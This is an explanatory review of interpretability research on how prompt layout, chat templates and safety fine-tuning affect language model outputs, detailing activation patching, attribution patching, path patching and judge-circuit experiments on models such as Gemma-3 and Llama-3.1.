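# Locating the effects of prompt format and safety training inside language models

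## What a format effect is and where a language model could carry it

A language model computes its answer from the exact characters of a prompt, including ones that most readers would ignore, such as a colon, a line break or the marker between the user's turn and the assistant's. A *format effect* is a change in a model's output caused by changing the prompt's layout or wrapping but not its content. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find the parts of a network that produce these effects. They use much the same tools to study *safety fine-tuning*, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests and respond safely.

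Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give an example of a format effect in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They showed Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. The model answered 3 when asked to rate their similarity from 1 to 5, but "No" when asked for a verdict of similar or dissimilar. Someone who saw only the rating would form a different view of the pair than someone who saw only the verdict, although the answers don't outright contradict each other because 3 is the middle of the scale.

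A request for a convincing phishing email can show the effect of safety training. A *base model*, which has been pretrained on a large body of text but not tuned to act as an assistant, continues the request as it would any other text. It may produce the email, a list of similar requests, or something that resembles a forum thread. The safety-trained version of the model will usually decline in a sentence or two. The prompt is exactly the same in both cases, so the difference lies in the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

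### How much the format matters

Studies of "format" change different things. Some make only cosmetic edits to punctuation, spacing and capitals. Others turn a multiple-choice question into an open one, or ask for the answer in a syntax such as JSON. The cosmetic edits fit the definition best, because asking for JSON adds an instruction and making a question open removes the list of options.

The best-known figures for cosmetic edits come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt and measured the *spread*, the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst. The spread reached 76 percentage points on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, but the median across models and settings was 7.5 points with ten random layouts per task. In one task,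 which involved sorting passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four equally common labels would score about 25%, so the poor layout probably pushed the model towards one wrong label rather than making it guess at random.

Sclar and colleagues also looked for regularities and found few. They built chains of three layouts, each one edit away from the last, and accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain about a third of the time, as expected by chance. A layout that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. The effect of a formatting choice such as a colon therefore depends on the rest of the prompt and on the model, which makes it less likely that one component handles format in general.

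Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on newer models in *When Punctuation Matters*. One of their layouts writes "Question:" and labels the options with letters, while another writes "QUESTION-" and numbers the options on separate lines. On ten tasks, the average spread was 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points on single tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that scale improves robustness.

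Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*. They changed only the character that separates worked examples in the prompt. Across 30 such characters, accuracy on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) varied by 18 to 29 points on three small open models. Llama 3.1 70B varied at least as much as the 8B version, and GPT-4o ranged from 33% to 79%. The results disagree partly because trying more formats can widen the gap between best and worst but never narrow it. GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 characters, so its worst score is an outlier. But the comparison within the Llama family better isolates the effect of size, since DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 also differ from the small models in their training. Most likely, typical losses have shrunk in the leading models, but some formats still cause large ones.

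The measured effect of format also depends heavily on how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They gave models 12 prompt templates per benchmark. When they scored Gemma-2 on a science exam by the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Seleznyov and colleagues, however, found that choosing the most probable option gave steadier results than generating an answer and matching the string. The two studies agree only that the scoring method can create or hide a format effect. Better scoring does not remove the effect entirely. Human graders in the study by Hua and colleagues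 gave the same verdict across all 12 templates for 73% of questions, but correctness changed on the other 27%.

Larger changes of format bring larger inconsistencies. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, 2026) rewrote exam items as multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B solved only 12.08% of items in all four forms, and training on all four raised this to 19.61%. Not all of this inconsistency is a format effect in the strict sense, because a true/false question is easier to guess than an open one, and human checkers judged that about 8% of the rewrites failed to preserve the answer.

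Structured output can lower accuracy through the prompt's request for a format or through the enforcement of that format during generation. Software that needs valid JSON often enforces it with *constrained decoding*, which blocks, at each step, every token that would break the required syntax. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without constrained decoding. Across six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it under the prompt alone. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy, or even gained some, from the request. This is good for users but a problem for interpretability research, because outside researchers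 can examine the internals only of models whose weights are public.

### From tokens to logits

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B) and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer contains a set of *attention heads* and an *MLP*, or multi-layer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives the arithmetic of a layer, which splits into two steps:

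$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the previous layer's output vector, and the formula omits some rescaling. The running vector $h$ at each token position is called the *residual stream*. Both steps add to it, so after the last layer it equals the original token vector plus the output of every head and MLP.

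A component "writes" to the residual stream by adding a vector to it, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) puts it. Later components cannot erase that vector and can cancel it only by adding its opposite. A component "reads" from the stream by applying a linear projection to it, in the usage of the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research. It therefore responds to some directions in the stream and not to others, so information about the layout may be present at a position without affecting every component there. The additive structure also makes *activation patching* possible, in which a researcher replaces one component's output with its output from another run and measures the effect on the answer.

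At each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, uses them to combine information from those positions, and writes the result to the current stream, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) contrasts this with an MLP, which operates only on the current position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which yields a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If we ignore the final rescaling, a component's direct contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of its output with that token's unembedding vector. Its indirect contribution, through later components that use its output,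 can be much larger and has no simple formula.

Suppose two prompts differ in format by one colon in the middle. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the two runs are identical up to the colon. After that, the difference can reach the final position only through attention heads, because MLPs do not move information between positions. Some heads might carry information about the layout itself. Others might carry the content of the question, but attend to different words because the layout has changed. MLPs at any later position can then amplify or transform what arrives.

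There is some evidence for both routes, but none of it is causal. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on the last hidden layer of Llama-2-7B, just before the first word of the answer. On every task, it identified which of ten layouts the prompt had used with at least 98% accuracy. The last layer therefore still contains information about the layout, but this does not show that the model uses it. Su and colleagues found that, on a dictionary-lookup task, separators that gave good accuracy went with higher attention to the relevant words. The higher attention may have caused the better answers, or both may have had another cause.

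Part of the effect lies outside any single pass through the network. Constrained decoding blocks tokens by changing the probabilities after the last layer, so no head or MLP does the blocking. Each token the model generates also becomes part of the input for the next. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured answers were shorter than their free-form counterparts, and that correct answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. This damage seems to build up through the model's own text, so a patching experiment that measures only the first answer token would miss most of it.

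### The chat template and the making of a safety-trained model

Chat models receive every message inside a *chat template*, a further layer of formatting made of fixed tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, often with room for a system message that holds the developer's standing instructions. Many models reserve special tokens for these markers that do not appear in ordinary text. The network processes template tokens like any others, with a residual stream at each position. These tokens are the same for every request, and the last few come after the user's message, so attention heads can copy information about the request into those positions before the model computes the first word of its reply. Researchers can thus compare the same template position across thousands of requests. They can also change the template itself, or leave it alone and vary the layout inside the user's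 turn, as Su and colleagues did.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by *post-training*, usually in several stages whose order and mixture vary between companies. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations in the chat template and learns to predict the assistant's replies. For harmful requests, the example reply is a refusal or a safe alternative. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and adjusts the weights to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a separate model trained on human preferences or a set of rules scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty commonly keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Developers can save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights,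 after each stage.

These procedures don't reserve a separate part of the network for refusal. Full fine-tuning can change any of the weights, including those that handle grammar, facts and layout. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether refusal ends up in a few components or in many.

### What to compare with what

The simplest experiment gives one model the same question in different layouts. Any difference in the output is by definition a format effect, and a difference inside the network that accounts for it may be where the effect is carried. This experiment can show how a finished model handles layout, but not when during training it began to handle layout that way.

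To study refusal, researchers more often keep the model and template fixed and compare harmful requests with harmless ones. This can show where the network separates the two kinds of request and which components turn that separation into a refusal. But the requests also differ in wording and topic. If only the harmful requests mention explosives, a component that responds to the topic of explosives will look like one that responds to danger. Even a well-matched set can't show whether safety training created the distinction, because a base model may already represent harmful text differently even if it doesn't refuse harmful requests.

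Researchers can address that question directly by giving the same prompt to two checkpoints. Every internal difference then comes from the weights, and researchers can ask which of the changed components account for the new behaviour. But post-training changes tone, length and helpfulness as well as safety, so a component that differs between checkpoints may have nothing to do with refusal. Researchers must also choose whether to use the chat template for both models. The template contains markers that the base model may never have seen in training, but omitting it takes the tuned model outside the format in which it learned to refuse.

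## Designing an activation-patching experiment for two prompt formats

Giving a model the same question in two formats can show that format affects its answer, and activation patching can help locate that effect inside the network. An *activation* is any vector the network computes while producing its answer, such as the output of one attention head at one token. Researchers run the model on one prompt, the *donor*, and save its activations. They then run it on another prompt, the *recipient*, replace one activation with the saved version, and let the rest of the network continue. If the answer moves towards the donor's, the copied activation carried something that distinguishes the two prompts.

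The information a patch carries depends on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark the same, so it locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. Similarly, patching between two layouts of the same question can locate the parts that deal with format.

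### The procedure

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. The plain prompt begins with "Question:" and ends with "Answer:", and the chat prompt puts the same text inside the model's chat template. The experiment has five steps.

1. Write both prompts and compare their tokens. The question and options should match exactly, and the answer should be the same token in both formats. Some tokenizers treat "A" after a space and "A" after a line break as different tokens.
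2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the recipient prompt and record how strongly it prefers A to B.
4. Run the recipient prompt again with one activation replaced by the donor's, and record the preference again.
5. Repeat step 4 for other layers, positions and heads, and repeat the whole procedure for other questions.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the method as the three runs in steps 2 to 4 and compares its main variants. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) specifies precisely how to patch a single head. The patch replaces the head's output at one position, just before the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. All other heads, positions and MLPs run as usual, so the later ones respond to the changed input.

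An exhaustive sweep takes a lot of compute. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so a 200-token prompt allows 204,800 patches of one head at one position, each requiring a separate run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to individual components later. But replacing the residual stream at *every* position of a layer cannot show where an effect is located, because all later layers receive exactly what they received in the donor run. The model gives the donor's answer whichever layer the researchers choose. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) restricts its residual-stream patches to one position for this reason.

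Researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers together to get a stronger signal. Zhang and Nanda tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older open model from OpenAI. Patching 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLPs together gave peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the effects from patching each MLP separately. A strong peak from patching several layers together is therefore a joint effect of those layers, and Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

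### Recovery, and why the direction matters

*Recovery* is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}$$

Each term is a score from one run, usually the *logit difference*, which here is the logit of A minus the logit of B. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it reproduced the donor's score. A patch can also move the score away from the donor's, which gives a value below 0, or past it, which gives a value above 1.

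In this invented example, the logit difference is 3 in the plain format and −1 in the chat format, so the model answers correctly only in the plain format. Copying one head's output from the plain run into the chat run raises the chat run's logit difference to 1. Copying the same head's output from the chat run into the plain run lowers the plain run's logit difference only to 2.6.

| Donor | Recipient | Donor score | Recipient score | Patched score | Recovery |
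|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Chat | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |
| Chat | Plain | −1 | 3 | 2.6 | −0.4 / −4 = 0.1 |

Patching the head's plain-format output into the chat-format run closes half of the gap between the two formats, but removing that output from the plain-format run reduces the plain format's advantage by only a tenth. A component can therefore be sufficient for an effect without being necessary, though both are matters of degree here.

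If each head added a fixed amount to the logit difference, taking the head's plain-format output out of the plain run would remove the same 2 points that moving it into the chat run adds. The actual loss is 0.4, so the head's influence depends on the rest of the network. One possible reason is that another head in the plain run supplies the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such redundancy to an OR gate, in which either input is enough. They also describe "backup heads", which become active when researchers disable the head that normally performs the task. In one earlier study they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the loss. In the invented example, it would have to make up 80%.

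An AND gate gives the opposite pattern. Suppose the right answer requires one head to find the question and another to match it to the option labels, and the chat format disrupts both. Patching either head alone from the plain run into the chat run doesn't restore the right answer, but patching either one from the chat run into the plain run prevents it. A researcher who patched heads one at a time, and only from plain to chat, would miss both.

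Heimersheim and Nanda call a patch from a clean prompt into a corrupted one *denoising*, and the reverse *noising*. These names fit poorly when both prompts are valid layouts of the same question, so researchers comparing formats should state which format the patched activations came from.

High recovery also doesn't show where an effect begins. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". When the recipient contains random words instead, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the answer, because that output already includes the head's contribution from the donor run. Restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising, by contrast,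 shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Likewise, a late component with high recovery in a format experiment may only be passing on a difference that arose many layers earlier.

A small denominator also makes the measured recovery unreliable. If a model scores 3.0 in one format and 2.9 in the other, a random change of 0.1 looks like full recovery. Researchers therefore usually discard pairs with a small gap. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process drug names, kept only cases in which the unpatched probabilities differed by more than 0.1. The results then apply only to questions on which the change in format matters.

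### When the two formats have different lengths

Most activation-patching experiments change a name or a number and keep the prompt the same length. A chat template adds tokens before and after the question, so a word at position 5 of the plain prompt might be at position 17 of the chat prompt. The template's tokens have no counterpart in the plain prompt. Researchers therefore have to decide which activation replaces which, and each choice hides some of the format's effects.

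Researchers can keep token positions aligned by choosing formats with the same number of tokens. Swapping one separator character for another, as Su and colleagues did, keeps every later token in place as long as each character is a single token. *What's in a Name?* compared real drug names with partly or wholly invented ones, and kept only the 168 sets in which both the names and the full prompts matched in token count. Equal lengths allow a clean head-by-head comparison, but requiring them rules out many comparisons that people care about, including a chat template against plain text. Adding filler tokens to the shorter prompt would equalise the lengths, but it would also create a third format with its own effects.

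In their study of models that grade text, Feldhus and colleagues instead matched lengths within each format, using pairs of prompts that differed in the correct judgement. They did this for two formats and compared the components they found in each. This method doesn't require aligning a rating prompt with a yes/no prompt. But the activation differences within each pair come from the judgement, so the role of format can be seen only by comparing the two sets of components.

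Another option is to match only the words that both prompts share and leave the template tokens alone, but this can miss the effect. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) added a learned prefix, a series of vectors trained to change a model's verdict on a syllogism. A prefix of length *m* moves each later token by *m* places, so the study copied activations at one layer from position *i* in the run without the prefix to position *i + m* in the run with it. In 24 cases on a Gemma model, copying activations at all the prompt tokens gave a recovery of 0.786, while copying them only at the syllogism tokens gave approximately zero. Copying them only at the answer position gave 0.012.

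The broad patch also covered the instruction, the delimiters, the explanation of the labels and the answer cue. The study did not patch these parts separately, so any of them, or several together, could have produced the effect. These parts also usually differ between templates, so a format experiment that patches only the shared question could miss a large effect.

Matching positions by content causes a problem in GPT-2, which adds a vector for absolute position to each token's embedding before the first layer. Copying the residual stream from one position to another therefore also copies information about the donor's position. Most recent open models encode position inside the attention calculation instead, which reduces the problem.

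*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* matches token positions more flexibly. Its prompts share section markers such as "SITUATION" and "TASK", which serve as fixed points. Tokens between markers are matched by relative position, so a token a third of the way through a section maps to the token a third of the way through the same section in the other prompt. This suits two versions of one structured template, but plain text has no markers to match with those of a chat template. The method may also pair unrelated words within a long section.

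The last token is the easiest position to align, because every prompt has one and the model predicts its first answer token there. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied states from any position of a run with written-out reasoning into the last position of a run where the model answered directly, so the two prompts did not need to be the same length. But a plain prompt may end with a colon, while a chat template may end with a line break after the assistant marker. A patch between last positions therefore transfers some information about the token as well as about the question.

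Patching only the last token of the prompt also misses effects at earlier tokens. In *What's in a Name?*, patches on the medical model Meditron3 had their largest effect, 0.27, at the last token of the prompt in layer 25, but patching the last token of the subject had an effect of 0.18 as early as layer 4.

Researchers comparing a plain prompt with a chat prompt can sensibly start by patching the last token, which shows the layer at which the format difference reaches that position. Patching the words the prompts share can then test whether the difference comes from a changed representation of the question. If those patches recover little of the effect, the template tokens are the next candidates, and researchers can patch them directly by using two templates of equal length.

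Averaging over questions of different lengths raises a separate difficulty. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) group tokens into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores within each span. This allows comparisons across questions, but each donor and recipient must still line up before researchers can compute the scores. They also show that if researchers ignore position, a connection's scores can cancel when it helps at one token and hurts at another. In GPT-2 small, allowing such cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was applied to different subsets of the data.

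### What to measure

The size of a patching effect depends on the metric used to measure it. Probability is the most intuitive choice, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The same contribution from a head can therefore look negligible in one format and large in another.

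Scoring by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found two heads that make "Mary" less likely. In the corrupted run, the average probability of the right name was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022, which missed the cut-off of about −0.027. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used the logit difference as the score. The same problem will appear whenever a bad format has already pushed the probability of the right answer close to zero.

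The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise all the candidate answers equally, such as a head that favours any name. Both guides prefer it for these reasons, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes its normalised version as standard. But the metric can show recovery when a patch only damages the model. A recipient often favours a wrong answer, as in the invented example, where its score is −1. If a patch scrambles the model so that it no longer favours A or B, the score rises to 0 and the formula gives a recovery of 0.25, although no useful information has passed from the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately to see whether the right answer gained or the wrong one lost.

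The difference must also mean the same thing in both formats. A model may answer "A" after a plain prompt but begin a chat reply with "The", in which case the logits of A and B at the first position reveal little about its eventual answer. Researchers can end both prompts with the same opening words, such as "The answer is", although this changes the format they set out to study. When one format requires a rating and the other a yes or no, they share no answer tokens to compare. For ratings, Feldhus and colleagues use the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities, so a shift in probability from 3 towards 4 counts even if the most probable rating stays at 3.

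Alternatively, researchers can let the patched model write a reply and check its behavior. This is the only one of these measures that captures effects that build up over many tokens, as with structured output. It also suits refusals, which can open with different words. However, it takes more compute, varies from sample to sample and gives an all-or-nothing result for each reply. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy and similar scores may show no effect from a component that contributes half of what is needed to change the output, and may attribute the whole change to the component that supplies the rest. They consider such scores better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis than to searching for components.

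A sensible experiment would use the logit difference to search for influential patches, then generate full replies for those with the largest effects. It should also specify whether it patches only while the model processes the prompt or also at each generated token, since repeated patches can have a much larger effect on a long reply.

### What to put in place of an activation

Instead of patching in an activation from another prompt, researchers can *ablate* a component, which removes its contribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines two common forms. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset.

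Replacing activations with zeros, called zero ablation, is simple, but training doesn't make zero a neutral value. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning it puts the network in a state unlike those it normally encounters. The answer may then change because later layers received unfamiliar input.

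A mean is usually closer to normal values than zero is, and Heimersheim and Nanda call it slightly more principled. But in a format experiment, the result depends on which prompts go into the average. An average over chat prompts removes the details of the question but keeps whatever all chat prompts have in common, including their format. If the dataset mixes formats, the average may lie between them and match no prompt the model would ever receive.

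Some researchers instead create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. Their results on the sentences about John and Mary suggest that noise disrupts the mechanism itself. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. With a matched replacement, these heads kept the same pattern with the names' roles swapped, but with noise they split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads brought back the full logit difference after a matched replacement (1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49).

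Both guides therefore recommend matched prompts where possible. For format, this means putting the same question in another valid layout, which keeps the activations realistic and isolates the effect of format. Ablation is less specific. If removing a head ruins the answer in the chat format, the head may handle the template or something more general, such as English grammar.

Matched prompts cannot reveal a component that behaves identically in both runs. The choice of contrast can also change the result considerably. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the heads that copy the right name to the output when they altered the second "John", but nearly every technique found all three heads when they altered the first two names. A format study that tests only the presence of a colon may similarly miss heads that respond to line breaks or role markers, so its conclusions apply only to that contrast.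 Zhang and Nanda tested changes of content in models with up to 6 billion parameters, and they patched only from the clean run to the corrupted one. Extending their advice to formats is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it.

### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching* avoids most of the separate runs by estimating their results. Write $a_r$ for an activation in the recipient run, $a_d$ for the matching one in the donor run, and $M$ for the score. The estimated effect of the patch is

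$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a_r)\cdot(a_d-a_r)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a_r)$ gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiplying each rate by the difference in that number between the two runs, then adding up the products, estimates the total change in the score. Dividing that total by the gap between the donor's and the recipient's scores gives an estimated recovery. Cirillo and colleagues explain that two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate this for every component. The two prompts still need to be aligned, because the formula subtracts one activation from the other.

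The formula assumes that the score would keep changing at its initial rate all the way from $a_r$ to $a_d$. Networks often do not behave so simply. If $\delta = a_d - a_r$, the largest part of the error is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the estimate but quadruples this error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive it and find that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, and much less from the patched component. They concentrate on changes to a single token. Switching templates changes many tokens and probably moves activations further, so the estimates may well be worse for formats.

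One known failure of the linear estimate occurs when a head puts almost all its attention on one word. The softmax, which turns the head's raw scores into weights that add up to 1, is nearly flat there. The gradient is therefore close to zero, and so is the estimated effect, even if the donor's activation would shift the head's attention completely to another word. *AtP* (2024) corrects this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for the layers after it. The correction is especially relevant to format, because a new layout may work by changing where heads attend.

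Measured errors in attribution patching vary widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between estimated and exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the exact effects. Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, with the highest values on factual recall. In GPT-2 small, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, so exact tests of only the top 20 heads by attribution would have missed it.

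Adding the second-order term to the estimate lowered the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the remaining one, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the activations differed too much between the runs for a single correction. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced that error to 18%. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead run exact patches on a sample of components and use the errors to adjust the other estimates. On a single prompt, this lowered the error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time checking the largest estimates. The reduction was much larger for average effects on factual completion, at 75% to 79% compared with uncorrected averages, because a component tends to have similar errors on many prompts of the same task.

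Attribution patching is therefore useful for choosing which components to patch exactly, as long as researchers also patch some components with low estimates. It also needs a separate backward pass for each patching direction, because researchers can't use the gradient from the chat run to predict how the plain run will respond. If they reuse that gradient with the sign reversed, the estimates for the two directions will always be equal in size. In the invented example, this would hide the difference between 0.5 and 0.1.

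### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything after it. If patching head A changes the answer, the effect may run straight from A to the output, or it may pass through a later head B. *Path patching* separates these routes by letting the new activation reach only one chosen component.

To test the route from A to B, researchers first compute what B would produce in the recipient run if it received A's output from the donor run and its other inputs stayed the same. They then rerun the recipient prompt, replacing only B's output with this computed version. Any change in the answer must have travelled from A through B. Heimersheim and Nanda use this to distinguish two circuits that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A acts only through B, while in the other, A affects the output directly and B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it.

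Path patching could show whether a head that attends to the chat markers affects the answer directly or through later heads. To test how much of an effect depends on where heads attend, researchers can also freeze the attention weights at their values from the recipient run while they patch. The remaining effect must come from the content that heads copy and from the MLPs. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that 90% of the effect of replacing a whole state remained after such freezing. Those experiments did not compare prompt formats, and the share could be much lower if format acts mainly by redirecting attention.

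The main practical limit on path patching is the number of possible routes. The model with 1,024 heads has about half a million pairs of heads in different layers, even before counting positions. Researchers therefore usually use it only on a few components that simpler tests have already identified. Path patching also has the alignment problem. *InversionView* (2024) points out that when the relevant positions change from one input to another, researchers must either merge all positions into one route, which hides what each position does, or trace a separate circuit for each input and then work out what the circuits have in common.

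## Format effects that arise when a decision is turned into an answer

In the example of the boy jumping into a lake, Gemma-3-12B gave a similarity rating of 3 out of 5 but a verdict of "No". It may have judged the pair differently in each format, or reached the same judgement both times and converted it into an answer differently. Feldhus and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They propose that a model acting as a judge has a shared core, the "Latent Evaluator", which passes its result to separate output parts for each format, the "Task Formatters". If so, some of the apparent unreliability of language models as judges comes from the output stage, and reading the core directly would avoid it.

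The experiments used five instruction-tuned models: Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama-3.1-8B. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how positive a Yelp review was, and how helpful a chatbot's reply was. In one version of each task they had to answer with a rating from 1 to 5, and in another with a label such as yes or no.

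### Tracing a judgement through the network

Feldhus and colleagues used *position-aware edge attribution patching* (PEAP), a method from Haklay and colleagues. An *edge* connects one component, the sender, to a later component that reads its output, the receiver. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* had used gradients to score edges. PEAP scores edges separately at each token position and adds edges that run from one position to another. A judge needs these added edges to compare two sentences and carry the result to the end of the prompt.

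For rating prompts, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose two prompts with the same template and number of tokens but opposite correct judgements, such as one with a grammatical sentence and one with an ungrammatical sentence. Call one "clean" and the other "corrupted".
2. Run the model on both and compute the expected rating, $\text{EV} = \sum_r r\,P(r)$, where $P(r)$ is the probability of rating $r$. A model that gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4 has an expected rating of 3.4.
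3. Subtract each sender's output in the corrupted run from its output in the clean run.
4. Run one backward pass on the corrupted prompt to find how fast the expected rating changes with each receiver's input.
5. Multiply the sender's difference by the receiver's gradient to score each edge, combine the scores over many pairs of prompts, and rank the edges by size.

For a sender $S$ and a receiver $R$ at the same position, the score is

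$$\text{score}(S \to R) = m\,(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corr}})\cdot \nabla_{R}\,\text{EV}$$

The product estimates the edge's effect because the sender adds its output to the residual stream, so a change in $S$ changes the input to $R$ by the same amount, apart from rescaling. The factor $m$ is +1 if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower one. Half the pairs go in each direction, so their scores would cancel without $m$.

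For edges between positions, the sender is an attention head's value vector $V_i$, which holds what the head can copy from position $i$, and the receiver is the head's output $Z_j$ at position $j$:

$$\text{score}(V_i \to Z_j) = m\,A_{j,i}\,(V_i^{\text{clean}} - V_i^{\text{corr}})\cdot \nabla_{Z_j}\,\text{EV}$$

The formula that Feldhus and colleagues give holds the attention weight $A_{j,i}$ fixed, so it could underrate a connection that affects the judgement mainly by redirecting attention. Haklay and colleagues also approximate the effect of changing a head's queries and keys, which determine its attention weights.

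The top-ranked edges form a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is supposed to account for a behaviour. To test a circuit, Feldhus and colleagues started from the corrupted run, restored the clean activations on the top edges, and measured the median share of the gap in expected rating that this recovered. Restoring at most 200 edges gave nearly full recovery in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, while restoring random edges recovered almost nothing. For comparison, the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges.

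The other four combinations did worse. Gemma-3-12B's recovery stayed near zero on both reviews and helpfulness. Llama-3.1-8B's recovery on reviews peaked at about 40% and then declined as more edges were added. On entailment, it rose slowly. In the two Gemma-3-12B cases, circuits from separate halves of the data still shared 22% to 26% of their edges, compared with less than 7% by chance. PEAP can therefore repeatedly pick out similar edges even when those edges do not account for the answer.

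At the other extreme, five edges were enough for helpfulness in Gemma-3-27B, probably because they lie deep in the network. These late edges may only pass on a judgement that the model formed in earlier layers, as in the imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit.

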